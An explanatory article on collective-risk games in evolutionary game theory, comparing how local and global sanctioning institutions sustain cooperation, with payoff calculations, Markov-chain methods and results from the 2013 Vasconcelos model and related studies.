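# Local and global sanctioning institutions in collective-risk games

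## The collective-risk game and the problem of paying for sanctions

Agreements to protect a shared good, such as a stable climate, tend to fail when too many parties free-ride by benefiting without contributing. Fines are an old remedy, but those drafting an agreement must decide whether one body should fine free-riders everywhere or each group should have its own body to fine its free-riders.

Theorists have studied this question with the collective-risk game, in which everyone in a group may lose their endowment if too few members contribute. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) compared many small institutions, each fining free-riders in its own group, with one institution covering the whole population. The small institutions sustained far more cooperation when players thought the risk of loss was low.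 When players thought the risk was high, most groups succeeded without any institution, and either kind helped only a little.

### The game

In a simple collective-risk game, four players each hold 100 units and decide whether to pay 10 towards a common target. Those who pay are called cooperators, and those who don't are called defectors. The group needs at least three cooperators to meet the target, so the contribution threshold is three. If the group meets it, each cooperator ends with 90 units and each defector with 100. If it falls short, the payments achieve nothing, and all four players lose what they have left with probability r. This probability is called the perceived risk because players act on the danger they believe in, which may be smaller than the real one.

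One payment changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other three players pay. Suppose r is 0.2. The remaining player then does better by paying, which leaves 90 units for certain, than by refusing, which leaves 100 units with probability 0.8, or 80 on average. If fewer than two of the others pay, the player's money is wasted, and if all three pay, it is unnecessary. No player can therefore gain by changing their choice alone when nobody pays or when exactly three do. A group in which nobody pays can get stuck there, even though everyone would do better if three paid. When three do pay, the result is unfair to them, because the defector keeps 100 units and they keep only 90 each.

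Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, were the first to test the dilemma with real people. Students played in groups of six. Each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds, seeing after every round what the others had given. The group had to collect €120, half of its total wealth, so a fair share was €20 each. If the group fell short, its members lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups playing at each risk level. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50%, and none at 10%.

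The expected payoffs explain much of this. A group that pays its fair shares leaves each member €20 for certain. A group that pays nothing leaves each member €4 on average at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Players in the low-risk version who let the target go were therefore better off financially. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that the worst result is a near miss, because the players have then given up almost half their money and still face the draw. In the four-player example, the contribution is only a tenth of the endowment, so a group in which everyone pays does better than one in which nobody pays as soon as r exceeds 0.1. With a contribution this small, there is a wide range of risks at which players would benefit from success but may still fail to achieve it.

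Players can free-ride even when the risk is very high. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, ran the same design in early 2023 with £40 endowments, a £120 target and a 90% risk. In the 30 groups that played this basic version, average contributions stayed below the fair share of £12 per group per round until the eighth round. Nobody in the experiment could fine free-riders. Some players held back throughout and relied on the others to cover the gap, which was the others' best response.

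### Copying, random change and the tipping point

An experiment like this covers only ten rounds among strangers, so theorists use evolutionary game theory to study what happens in the long run. In these models, players don't work out the best strategy in advance. They form groups at random from a larger population, and each strategy earns an average payoff over all the groups its users might land in. From time to time, one player compares payoffs with another chosen at random and may copy that player's strategy. Copying is more likely when the other player's advantage is larger. Occasionally a player instead switches strategy at random, regardless of payoff, which is called a mutation.

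This is a crude picture of a government, and an even cruder one of a negotiation. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, defend it by arguing that people's choices about public goods respond to what their peers do and achieve, and that parties can reopen agreements. Random switching represents all the other circumstances that lead someone to change strategy.

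Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, applied this process to a population with only cooperators and defectors. Their result turns on how often a contribution is decisive. Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population. In the four-player example, the chance that exactly two of a player's three companions cooperate is 3x²(1 − x). Cooperating earns more than defecting, on average, when

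3x²(1 − x) × r > 0.1,

where 0.1 is the contribution as a share of the endowment. The left side is the chance of being decisive multiplied by the loss a decisive player prevents. Now, 3x²(1 − x) never rises above 4/9, its value when two-thirds of the population cooperate. So if r is below 0.1 ÷ 4/9, or 0.225, defectors earn more whatever the mix, and copying carries the population to full defection.

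In a group of N players that needs M cooperators to reach its target, a player's contribution is decisive when exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 players cooperate. The probability of this is highest when the share of cooperators is (M − 1)/(N − 1). The critical risk is the contribution, as a fraction of the endowment, divided by that maximum probability.

Above the critical risk a cooperative state appears, but the population moves toward it only when enough members already cooperate. At r = 0.3 in the four-player game, the tipping point is about 45% cooperators. Below that, the share of cooperators falls because most groups are too far from the target for one more payment to help. Above it, the share rises until it reaches a resting point at about 84%. If the share is higher than that, it falls back, since most groups already have the three payers they need and a fourth payment is redundant.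 Raising r to 0.5 lowers the tipping point to about 31% and raises the resting point to about 92%, so cooperation becomes easier to reach and more widespread.

Full defection remains stable at any level of risk in this calculation because a lone payment achieves nothing. It has also remained stable in more elaborate models. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) let the cost of cooperating and the risk rise as defection spreads and fall as cooperation spreads. The state with no cooperators, maximum risk and maximum cost was always stable. Some settings also had stable states with cooperators, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost then determined where the population ended up.

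In a small population, random changes and lucky copying can more easily push the share of cooperators past the tipping point. Santos and Pacheco calculated how much time a population of 50, playing in groups of six that needed three cooperators, would spend at each possible mix of cooperators and defectors. At high risk, it spent most of its time in mixes where cooperators prevailed, wherever it started. They also found that cooperation declined as groups grew larger, both when the threshold stayed at two cooperators and when it rose with group size. This effect appears even without institutions, so it matters when comparing small institutions with large ones.

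These models simplify the experiment that inspired them. Abou Chakra and Traulsen note that earlier models with two strategies reduce a ten-round game to a single decision. They instead simulated players who could respond to the running total, and at high risk the successful strategy was to give nothing in the first half of the game and a full fair share in the second. The simpler models omit this timing but keep the main effect of risk, since the simulated players also gave nothing when the risk was low and usually met the target when it was high.

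### Who pays for the fines

In the large-population calculation, fear of loss does not sustain cooperation below the critical risk. A fine could help if it costs a defector more than contributing would have. However, somebody has to pay for imposing the fines.

Monitoring and enforcement cost money, and the cooperation they secure also benefits people who don't pay for them. A system of sanctions is therefore a public good too. A player can contribute to the original target and leave others to fund the sanctions that protect it, which is second-order free-riding. This player avoids both the fine for defecting and the cost of enforcement, and so always earns a little more than a player who pays for the target and the sanctions. As players copy the higher-earning strategy, fewer of them fund the sanctions. Once too few do, the fines stop and defectors return.

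Players could also fine the second-order free-riders, but then someone might decline to pay for those fines, and the same problem would recur at every level. Another problem is that when everyone contributes, nobody has a reason to punish, so a player who would have punished looks exactly like one who would not.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) addressed this by comparing two ways of organising punishment. In peer punishment, individuals fine defectors after the game, at their own expense. In pool punishment, players pay into a fund before the game, without knowing whether there will be anyone to punish. The paper likens pool punishment to paying towards a police force, and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. A pool costs more when everyone cooperates, because its members still have to pay. But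 it also shows who has not paid for enforcement, which makes second-order free-riders easy to find.

The pool's survival depends on using that information. In the game that Sigmund and colleagues analysed, players could also sit out and take a modest fixed income. When the pool fined second-order free-riders along with defectors, pool punishers took over the population in the long run. When it fined only defectors, pool punishers made up a seventh of the population and there was little cooperation. If nobody could sit out, the population consisted of free-riders whether or not the pool fined second-order free-riders.

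Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, reached a similarly strict result with players on a grid who interacted only with their neighbours. Perc tracked the punishment fund's balance and found that the fund could cover its costs only where second-order free-riders had died out. By contrast, under favourable conditions it could stay in balance with defectors occupying up to half the grid. Perc acknowledges that this sharp contrast is partly due to the set-up, in which punishers pay unconditionally and cannot settle into a stable mix with cooperators who do not pay.

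The 2013 model uses pool punishment, but participation is compulsory and nobody fines second-order free-riders. Sigmund and colleagues needed optional participation and second-order fines to sustain pool punishment, and without them sanctions would be expected to collapse in the game they studied. That game had no threshold and no risk of collective loss, and each contribution simply benefited the other players. In a collective-risk game a contribution can be decisive, so cooperation does not depend on fines alone. It remains unclear how much further an institution can raise cooperation before second-order free-riders undermine it, and whether its scale makes a difference.

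### Local and global institutions

To study that, Vasconcelos and colleagues added a third strategy, the punisher, to the game. Punishers contribute to the group's target just as cooperators do, and also pay a tax towards a sanctioning institution. If the number of punishers reaches the founding threshold, the institution is established and fines every defector within its reach. Otherwise the tax has no effect. Cooperators pay no tax and face no fine, so they are second-order free-riders in this model.

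The two kinds of institution differ in whose taxes count and whom they can fine:

- A **local institution** is a sanctioning body that the punishers in one group found for that group. Only their number counts towards the founding threshold, and only that group's defectors pay the fine. One group may have an institution while the next has none.
- A **global institution** is a single sanctioning body that punishers across the population found together. Once there are enough of them, it fines every defector, including those in groups without a single punisher. Until then it fines nobody.

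Vasconcelos and colleagues give the United Nations as an example of a global institution. A system of many local institutions is closer to what political scientists call polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making centres take account of one another.

In both versions the target is local. Each group meets or misses its own contribution threshold, and its members keep or lose their endowments accordingly. The global institution polices many separate games, with no single planetary target to protect. This matters when applying the result to the atmosphere, which all groups share. It may also favour local institutions, because each one covers the same group as the good it protects. A later article, *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning*, reports that costly punishment institutions come under threat when the process for adopting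 them does not match the scale of the public good. In the 2013 model only the global institution has this mismatch. The mismatch shrinks as groups grow, and it would disappear if one group included the whole population, because the local and global institutions would then be the same.

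## Building and solving the model with both kinds of institution

The local and global versions of the model share almost all of their mathematics, so a short program can solve both by changing only one line. The program calculates what each strategy earns in a single group and averages those payoffs over all the groups a player might land in. It then converts the averages into probabilities that players copy each other's strategies, and uses these to find how much time the population spends in each possible mix of strategies.

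### Payoffs and fines

Vasconcelos and colleagues used these baseline values, with the endowment set to 1:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Players in the population | 100 |
| N | Players in a group | 4 |
| M | Contribution threshold | 3 (75% of the group) |
| K | Founding threshold | Local: 1 punisher (25% of the group). Global: 25 punishers (25% of the population) |
| b | Endowment | 1 |
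| c | Contribution | 0.1 |
| t | Tax | 0.03 |
| F | Fine | 0.3 |
| β | Strength of selection | 5 |
| μ | Mutation probability | 0.01 (1/Z) |

The game is the four-player example from before. The fine is three times the contribution and ten times the tax. The perceived risk, r, varies from run to run.

Let j_C and j_P be the numbers of cooperators and punishers in a group. Both kinds of player contribute, so the group succeeds if j_C + j_P is at least M. Let S be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Before any payments, each member can expect to keep

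E = b × [1 − r × (1 − S)],

which is the whole endowment after a success and a share 1 − r of it, on average, after a failure. The payoffs are then:

- Cooperator: E − c
- Punisher: E − c − t
- Defector: E − A × F

Here A is 1 if an active institution covers the defector's group and 0 if none does. This is where the two versions differ:

- With local institutions, A = 1 if j_P ≥ K, so one punisher in the group is enough.
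- With a global institution, A = 1 if i_P ≥ K, where i_P is the number of punishers in the whole population, so there must be 25.

At a risk of 0.2, the payoffs come to:

| Player | Group meets its threshold | Group misses its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Punisher | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Defector, not fined | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Defector, fined | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A punisher always earns 0.03 less than a cooperator in the same group, which is the second-order free-rider's advantage. A defector who pays the fine earns less than either.

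Two details are easy to get wrong in code. An institution starts when the number of punishers reaches the founding threshold. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) write "exceeds" in the text of *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, but their equations start the institution at the threshold itself. In a group of four, requiring the number to exceed the threshold would mean needing two punishers instead of one. The model also subtracts the full contribution from players who go on to lose everything, so a cooperator who loses everything ends with −0.1, not zero.

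The size of the fine doesn't depend on how much tax the punishers have paid. If one punisher pays a tax of 0.03 in a group with three defectors, each defector loses 0.3, and nobody receives the money. In both versions, a small tax is therefore enough to impose large fines once the founding threshold is met.

### Averaging over possible groups

A strategy's fitness is its average payoff over all the groups its users could join. With i_C cooperators, i_P punishers and i_D defectors in the population, a player's N − 1 companions come at random from the other Z − 1 players. Write B(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability that a defector's companions include exactly j_C cooperators and j_P punishers is

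B(i_C, j_C) × B(i_P, j_P) × B(i_D − 1, N − 1 − j_C − j_P) ÷ B(Z − 1, N − 1).

This is hypergeometric sampling, or sampling without replacement. The formula subtracts 1 from i_D because a defector can't be their own companion. For a cooperator or a punisher, it subtracts 1 from i_C or i_P instead. The program multiplies each probability by the payoff in that group and adds the results. With three companions, there are only ten combinations to add. The program must also count the player as a member of their own group when it checks the thresholds, so that a punisher's own tax helps to found the institution.

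In a population of 50 cooperators, 10 punishers and 40 defectors, a cooperator's group succeeds if at least two of the three companions contribute, which has a probability of 0.644. At a risk of 0.2, the cooperator's fitness is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.644 − 0.1, or 0.829, and a punisher's is 0.799. A defector's group succeeds only if all three companions contribute, which has a probability of 0.218, so the defector's fitness is 0.844 before any fine.

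With local institutions, the defector has a 0.276 chance of having at least one punisher among its companions. Its average fine is therefore 0.083, which lowers its fitness from 0.844 to 0.761. With a global institution, ten punishers are too few to fine anyone, so the defector's fitness stays at 0.844. Defecting is thus the worst strategy in this population under local institutions and the best under a global one.

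A global institution is harsher on defectors than local institutions are once it is active. If 15 of the cooperators became punishers, bringing the number of punishers to 25, defectors would pay the fine in every group and their fitness would drop to 0.544. Under local institutions, their fitness would be 0.668 because some groups would still have no punisher.

### Copying and mutation

At each step, the program picks one player at random to reconsider their strategy. With probability μ, the player mutates and switches to one of the other two strategies at random. Otherwise, the program picks a second player as a possible model. If W_X and W_Y are the fitnesses of the first and second player, the first copies the second with probability

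1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (W_Y − W_X))).

This is the Fermi rule from statistical mechanics. When β is zero, players copy with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs. When β is very large, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less. At the baseline value of 5, players still make many mistakes. In the example population, a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator copies the cooperator with probability 0.58 under local institutions and 0.48 under a global one. Even a fitness gap equal to the full fine, 0.3, raises the probability only to 0.82.

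Putting these pieces together, the probability that a step turns one player from strategy L into strategy R is

T(L→R) = (1 − μ) × (i_L ÷ Z) × (i_R ÷ (Z − 1)) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (W_R − W_L))) + μ × i_L ÷ (2Z).

The last term contains a 2 because a mutating player has two other strategies to switch to. The text of the 2013 paper's supplement describes mutation as a random draw from all the available strategies, which would sometimes leave the player's strategy unchanged, but the supplement's equation doesn't allow that. Coding the mutation step from the text would produce a third fewer changes of strategy, which matters because the results depend on the mutation rate.

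### The Markov chain and its long-run behaviour

The numbers of cooperators and punishers fully describe the population, since everyone else is a defector. With 100 players, there are 5,151 possible mixes. Each step changes at most one player's strategy, so a mix can lead to at most six others. The probabilities of these changes depend only on the current mix, which makes the process a Markov chain.

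The program stores the step probabilities in a table with 5,151 rows and columns, most of whose entries are zero. The chance of staying put is whatever remains after subtracting the chances of all the possible changes, so each row adds up to 1. The aim is to find the stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each mix. If p(i) is that share for mix i, it satisfies

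p(i) = sum over all mixes k of p(k) × T(k→i).

Under the stationary distribution p, the population enters each mix as often as it leaves it. p is the eigenvector of the transposed table with eigenvalue 1, and standard software can find it directly. Mutation can bring back any strategy at any time, so the population can't get stuck in any mix permanently. There is therefore only one stationary distribution, and it doesn't depend on the starting point.

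Many earlier studies simplified this step by assuming either that mutations are so rare that the population never contains more than two strategies at once, or that payoffs barely affect copying. Vasconcelos and colleagues assumed neither. The first assumption would have been a serious problem here because it excludes populations with cooperators, punishers and defectors all present, where punishers, second-order free-riders and the defectors whom punishers might deter can affect one another.

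Existing software can do part of the work. EGTtools' *Apply analytical methods* documents a Python library for evolutionary games, including the replicator equation, which describes the same kind of process in an infinite population. The local model works with any tool that takes one payoff for each group composition. The global model needs two sets of payoffs, one for populations with fewer than 25 punishers and one for the rest, because the fine depends on people outside the group.

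A second output helps to explain the first. The gradient of selection is the average change in the number of players using each strategy in one step from a given mix. For cooperators, it is the chance of gaining one minus the chance of losing one:

T(D→C) + T(P→C) − T(C→D) − T(C→P).

The calculation for punishers has the same form. In the example population, local institutions give an average change per step of +0.035 cooperators, +0.004 punishers and −0.038 defectors. A global institution gives −0.006 cooperators, −0.005 punishers and +0.011 defectors. The population therefore drifts towards cooperation under local institutions and, more slowly, towards defection under a global one.

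Vasconcelos and colleagues plotted these changes as arrows on a triangle whose corners stand for populations of only cooperators, only punishers or only defectors. The arrows show where the population is most likely to go next, but not how long it stays there. Pacheco and colleagues make this point about the simpler two-strategy model, where only the stationary distribution shows how readily random changes carry a small population past the tipping point.

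### Group achievement and institution prevalence

Group achievement summarizes the stationary distribution in one number. For each mix, the program calculates the share of possible groups that contain at least M contributors. It then averages these shares, weighting each mix by the time the population spends in it. In the example population, where 60 of the 100 players contribute, 47% of the possible groups of four contain at least the required three contributors.

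The groups in this calculation must come from the whole population. The 2013 supplement describes the measure as a variant of the fitness formula, which fixes one player's strategy and draws only the other members at random. Sun and colleagues warn against centring the groups on one kind of player and give a formula that draws all N members at random. A group built around a defector, for example, would reach its threshold less often than a typical group.

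Institution prevalence is also an average over the stationary distribution, but it is calculated differently for local and global institutions. For local institutions, each mix contributes the share of groups with at least one punisher. For a global institution, it contributes 1 if there are at least 25 punishers and 0 otherwise. A mix with 24 punishers therefore counts as 0% for the global institution and 67% for local ones, while a mix with 25 counts as 100% and 69%. Because of this difference, a higher prevalence for local institutions doesn't mean that more defectors pay fines at any given moment.

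Prevalence is also a poor measure of success. A group of four punishers counts as having an institution even though it has nobody to fine, and a population can cooperate widely with few institutions if the risk is high enough. Prevalence is more useful for checking whether punishers persist. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the risk and found that local institutions prevailed for longer than a global one.

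### What the model finds

Group achievement in the baseline model depends heavily on the type of institution at a risk of 0.2 and hardly at all at 0.5:

| Perceived risk | No institution | Global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.07% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | about 93% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The figures for the two kinds of institution are from Vasconcelos and colleagues. They show the case without institutions only as a curve, so the figures in that column come from running the same steps with only cooperators and defectors.

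At a risk of 0.2, a global institution has no measurable effect, since the difference between 0.05% and 0.07% is too small to matter. When Sun and colleagues reran the model with the same settings, they got 0.07% for the global institution and 56.60% for local institutions. The agreement between the two papers' results is good evidence that the program implements the equations correctly, but not that the assumptions are right. The evidence would be stronger if Vasconcelos had not co-written both papers.

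A risk of 0.2 is just below the critical level of 0.225, so a modest amount of sanctioning can make a large difference. Local institutions provide it because a few scattered punishers are enough to start some of them, whereas a global institution needs 25 punishers at once.

At a risk of 0.5, a global institution adds about two percentage points to what players achieve without fines, and local ones add between four and five. The difference is small enough that someone choosing between them at this level of risk could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as the cost of running many separate institutions.

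The size of the local advantage also depends on the settings. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) kept the thresholds at 75% and 25% of the group but used groups of eight, a population of 140 and weaker selection. Half of the groups succeeded once the risk reached about 0.755 without institutions, or about 0.695 with local sanctions, which is a real but much smaller improvement. The fines were weaker too, since the defectors in a group shared a total penalty of only twice the tax collected there. If two punishers faced two defectors, each defector lost 0.06, less than the 0.1 they saved by not contributing.

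An average of 56.6% could also result from very different histories. Somewhat more than half of the groups might succeed at any given time, or the population might alternate between long periods in which nearly all groups succeed and long periods in which nearly all fail. The published descriptions of the population's behavior disagree. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that it settles into mixes with many cooperators and enough punishers to keep defectors out, but Sun and colleagues, describing the same case, write that it spends most of its time in mixes with many defectors. Steady partial success and repeated collapse would be very different outcomes for a real agreement, so anyone who rebuilds the model should look at the full stationary distribution as well as the average.

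Group achievement also does not measure how often players suffer a loss, because a group that misses its threshold at a risk of 0.2 still keeps its endowments four times out of five. At that risk, about 20% of groups lose their endowments without institutions, and about 9% do with local institutions. At a risk of 0.5, only about 3% lose them even without institutions, because so few groups miss the threshold. These figures assume that players perceive the risk correctly. If they believe the risk is 0.2 when it is 0.8, they behave the same way but lose four times as often, and local institutions prevent four times as many losses.

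The measure also leaves out the cost of success. At a risk of 0.2, players in a population of defectors keep 0.8 of their endowment on average. If every group succeeded, then before taxes and fines they would keep an average of between 0.9, when everyone contributes, and 0.925, when each group has exactly three contributors. At the risk players perceive, raising group achievement from 0% to 100% is therefore worth at most an eighth of the endowment to the average player.

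## Why small institutions start where a large one does not

At a risk of 0.2, local and global institutions give such different results because of what a small number of punishers can do.

### What a defector can expect to pay

The example population had ten punishers. A defector there meets three companions drawn from the other 99 players, and the chance that at least one of them is a punisher is

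1 − (89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97) = 0.276.

Multiplying this by the fine of 0.3 gives the expected local fine of 0.083.

The same calculation for other numbers of punishers gives:

| Punishers in the population | Chance of meeting at least one | Expected local fine | Global fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.009 | 0 |
| 5 | 14.5% | 0.044 | 0 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.083 | 0 |
| 13 | 34.8% | 0.104 | 0 |
| 17 | 43.5% | 0.131 | 0 |
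| 24 | 56.9% | 0.171 | 0 |
| 25 | 58.7% | 0.176 | 0.300 |

The global fine is zero until there are 25 punishers, at which point it takes its full value and is larger than the local fine. The expected local fine, however, rises a little with each new punisher.

### How many punishers are enough

If we ignore the risk of collective loss, cooperating beats defecting once the expected fine exceeds the 0.1 that a cooperator pays. This takes 13 punishers, since 12 produce an expected fine of only 0.097. A punisher pays 0.13 including the tax, so punishing beats defecting once there are 17 punishers. Both numbers are well below 25.

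The risk of loss lowers them, by an amount that depends on how many players already contribute. If n of the 100 players contribute, contributing raises a player's chance of being in a successful group by

(n − 1) × (n − 2) × (99 − n) ÷ (2 × 156,849),

where 156,849 is the number of ways to choose three companions from 99. Multiplying this by r gives the value of the loss that a contribution prevents, on average. At a risk of 0.2, the results are:

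| Who contributes | Average loss prevented | Punishers needed for cooperating to beat defecting | Punishers needed for punishing to beat defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone except the punishers | about 0.01 | 12 | 16 |
| Two-thirds of players | 0.088 | 2 | 5 |
| Almost everyone | about 0 | 13 | 17 |

When two-thirds of players contribute, the risk of loss offsets almost the whole cost of contributing. Local institutions only have to make up the remaining 0.012, and two punishers in a population of 100 are enough to do it.

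The risk term has little effect when almost no one or almost everyone cooperates, because a single contribution is then rarely decisive. Local institutions can therefore sustain cooperation in a partly cooperative population with very few punishers, but they need many more to start cooperation from nothing or to keep out the last few defectors.

### Starting from full defection

Suppose one punisher appears among 99 defectors, and players only copy each other, with no further mutation. When a punisher and a defector compare payoffs, the odds of losing a punisher rather than gaining one are e^(5 × gap) to 1, where the gap is the defector's payoff advantage and 5 is the strength of selection.

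Under a global institution, the gap starts at 0.13 and is still above 0.1 with 24 punishers, so the odds stay between 1.9 and 1.7 to 1 against the punishers over that range. Under local institutions, the odds start at 1.8 to 1 against the punishers, are about even at 15 punishers and favor them from 16 onwards.

These small differences multiply, so the chance that punishing spreads from one player to 25 before it dies out is about 1 in 1,150 with local institutions and about 1 in 5 million with a global one. In the full model, mutation adds new punishers and some cooperators along the way, which improves the odds in both cases. But punishing still has a much harder time spreading with a global institution, because nothing makes it easier until there are 25 punishers.

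Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar situation in their supplement, with 40 players in groups of ten and only two strategies at a time. With the risk set to zero, they compared punishers and defectors under local institutions with cooperators and defectors without any. Local fines roughly halved the pull towards defection, and defectors were in the minority for a significant amount of time. This test favors local institutions because it leaves out cooperators who would not pay the tax.

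The ability to start also depends on how the fine works. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) gave every group a fixed budget for incentives, so nobody had to found an institution. Punishment hardly moved the tipping point, although it raised cooperation once the population had passed it. Rewards did more to get cooperation started.

The likely reason is that the defectors in a group shared a fixed total penalty. With a budget of 0.02 per player in a group of ten, one lone defector would lose 0.2, but nine defectors would lose only about 0.022 each, far less than the 0.1 each saved by defecting. Local institutions can start in the 2013 model because its fine doesn't shrink as the number of defectors grows. A real institution with a limited enforcement budget might behave more like the one Góis and colleagues studied.

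### How a global institution rises and collapses

When nearly everyone defects, mutation keeps only one or two punishers in the population on average. A global institution can form only if that number rises to 25 by chance, even though selection pushes it down.

If this happens, every defector immediately loses 0.3, so a cooperator earns at least 0.2 more than a defector and a punisher at least 0.17 more. A defector who compares payoffs with a punisher copies the punisher with a probability of at least 0.70. The defectors soon disappear, apart from the occasional mutant.

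Once the punishers succeed, cooperators get the same protection without paying the punishers' tax, so they earn 0.03 more. At a selection strength of 5, a punisher who compares payoffs with a cooperator switches with probability 0.54, while a cooperator who compares payoffs with a punisher switches with probability 0.46. These probabilities are nearly equal, so the number of punishers falls slowly. A population with 50 punishers and 50 cooperators loses about two punishers every 100 steps, the time in which each player reconsiders once on average. The number of punishers takes roughly 3,000 steps to fall from 80 to 24.

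When the 25th punisher gives up, the fine drops from 0.3 to zero for everyone. Since a risk of 0.2 is below the critical level, the population returns to full defection and stays there until another unlikely run of punishers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same sequence, and other models contain parts of it. Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, placed players on a grid and limited the distance at which they could punish. When individuals punished defectors themselves, cooperators who never punished gradually replaced the punishers, and defectors invaded once too few punishers were left. Chance alone could cause this replacement, because punishers lost nothing when there was nobody to punish. In the 2013 model, punishers are taxed even when there are no defectors, which steadily favours cooperators who don't punish.

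*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) studied an institution that also needs a minimum number of founders but fines second-order free-riders too. Large enough fines allowed a population of contributors to resist both kinds of free-rider, if there were enough contributors to begin with. In finite populations, however, random fluctuations sometimes helped players who didn't pay for the institution take over. Second-order fines remove the financial reason to stop paying, but they don't by themselves solve the problem of starting an institution.

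Recovery is especially hard in the 2013 model because players can't sit out. In the model Sigmund and colleagues studied, sitting out gave cooperation and punishment repeated chances to return.

Bodnar and Salathé also found that sanctions with a longer reach always helped. This is consistent with the 2013 result, because in their model a longer reach lets the same punishers fine more defectors without requiring more founders. The global institution's reach is an advantage in the 2013 model too, but the institution needs 25 founders before it can do anything, and this is its weakness.

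### Why local institutions last longer

Local institutions lose punishers to cooperators with the same copying probabilities as global ones. Pacheco and colleagues therefore conclude that neither kind of institution is robust to free-riding.

Local institutions can start with far fewer punishers than a global one needs. Under either design, mutation replaces some of the punishers who stop punishing. In a population where everyone else earns about 0.03 more than a punisher, gains and losses balance at about six punishers. That is far too few for a global institution, but it produces an expected local fine of 0.052. At a risk of 0.2, this fine makes cooperating better than defecting whenever between 37 and 89 of the 100 players contribute.

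In the example population of 50 cooperators, 10 punishers and 40 defectors, nearly all of the punishers' growth under local institutions comes from mutation. They gain 0.0038 players per step from defectors and lose 0.0037 to cooperators, while mutation adds another 0.0035. Under a global institution, which isn't active with ten punishers, they lose players to defectors as well as to cooperators.

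The number of punishers therefore depends heavily on mutation, meaning random changes of strategy. If mutation were ten times rarer, the balance would fall from six punishers to less than one. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that more frequent mutation made both kinds of institution more common and more effective.

In the latest model in this line, by Garrido and colleagues, the founders of each local institution vote on whether to fine defectors or reward contributors. At a risk of 0.8, the 70 players in the cooperative state included 52 cooperators, 5 defectors and 13 founders, of whom 7 favored rewards and 6 favored fines. Here too, most players could skip the tax, and about 46% of groups of eight would still contain the two founders needed for an institution.

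This reserve of punishers may not last. Their number averages six but varies widely, because copying is almost random. The calculation that gives this average also implies that there are no punishers about an eighth of the time. A new one then appears after about 200 steps on average. At a risk of 0.2, a population with 86 contributors loses only about three of them in that time, so local institutions can often return before cooperation collapses. Cooperation can still collapse if several new punishers fail to spread.

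At a risk of 0.2, balancing copying against mutation gives a cooperative state with about 80 cooperators, 6 punishers and 14 defectors, in which about 91% of groups succeed. The average for local institutions is only 56.6%, which suggests that the population also spends long periods near full defection. Local institutions probably collapse too at this level of risk, but they recover often enough to make a difference.

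A rule that also fined second-order free-riders would remove the cooperators' advantage. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most subjects chose to fund a punishment pool when it also fined second-order free-riders.

### Why the difference shrinks at high risk

At a risk of 0.5, the possible loss alone makes cooperating better than defecting whenever between 33 and 91 of the 100 players contribute. With 91 contributors, 96% of groups meet their threshold. With six punishers and local institutions, that range widens to between 22 and 95 contributors, and 99% of groups succeed at the upper end. Local fines still deter some defectors, but few groups fail even without them.

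A global institution has even less effect, because cooperation at high risk does not stop punishers from giving up. Their number still fluctuates around six and reaches 25 only about 2% of the time. The population can do well even though the institution hardly ever exists.

Even the two percentage points that a global institution seems to add at this risk may have little to do with fines. With only cooperators and defectors, a mutating cooperator always becomes a defector. Adding punishers halves that chance, while a mutating defector still always becomes a contributor. At the point where copying and mutation balance, this change alone raises the typical number of contributors from about 88 to almost 90, and group achievement from about 93% to nearly 95%, even if nobody is ever fined. Group achievement with a global institution is 95.3%, so most of the apparent benefit probably comes from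 adding a third strategy. The comparison between local and global institutions doesn't have this problem, since both include punishers.

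## Testing whether the comparison is fair

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave local and global institutions the same players, tax, fine, risk and 25% founding threshold. Some of these choices look neutral but favour one kind of institution, while others affect both equally but may not match a real agreement.

### One founder or twenty-five

A local institution needs one player, a quarter of a group of four, so it requires no coordination, while a global institution needs 25 players, a quarter of the population.

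Requiring the same share of founders is a reasonable way to match the two designs. Requiring the same number is also reasonable, but would favour the global institution. If one punisher were enough to found an institution in either design, the global institution would be active whenever any local one was, and it would fine every defector in the population. Defectors would then do at least as badly under the global institution as under local ones, whatever the mix of strategies.

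The global institution's poor result at low risk depends heavily on its threshold of 25 punishers. Near full defection, mutation and copying together put five or more punishers in the population about 7% of the time, ten or more about 0.3% of the time, and 25 almost never. If the institution needed only five punishers, it could start often, and each time every defector would immediately lose 0.3.

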